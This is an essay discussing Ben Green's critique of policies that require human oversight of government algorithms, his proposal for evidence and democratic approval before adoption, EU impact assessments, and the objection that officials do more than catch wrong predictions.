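Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials must be free to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input. These policies depend on officials being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green thinks most research shows that they can't. Under such policies, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and present the official as the safeguard.

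Before the agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and to explain why an algorithm suits the decision at all. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

EU law requires public bodies and some private companies, including those that assess credit, to write an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must cover human oversight measures. Green would also require these organizations to show that the measures work.

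Defenders of oversight reasonably reply that catching wrong predictions is only part of an official's job. Officials can also listen to the person affected, notice what the record leaves out, change a decision on appeal and answer for it afterwards. An accuracy study might miss most of this work, even though it is where people have done best. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, did well when they had the caller's account to compare with a faulty score. Green's rule could block a useful algorithm because the study measured the wrong benefit. But an agency that kept its old procedure would not have to prove anything, even if its unaided staff made mistakes like those in the Los Angeles default judgments.

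The reply is a better reason to choose the evidence carefully than to do without it. An agency that values appeals can measure how often they correct mistakes, and a study that includes a group working without the algorithm would also test the old procedure. An agency that keeps an official in the process so that someone is answerable can defend that choice without accuracy figures, but it needs them if it tells the public that the official will catch the algorithm's mistakes.
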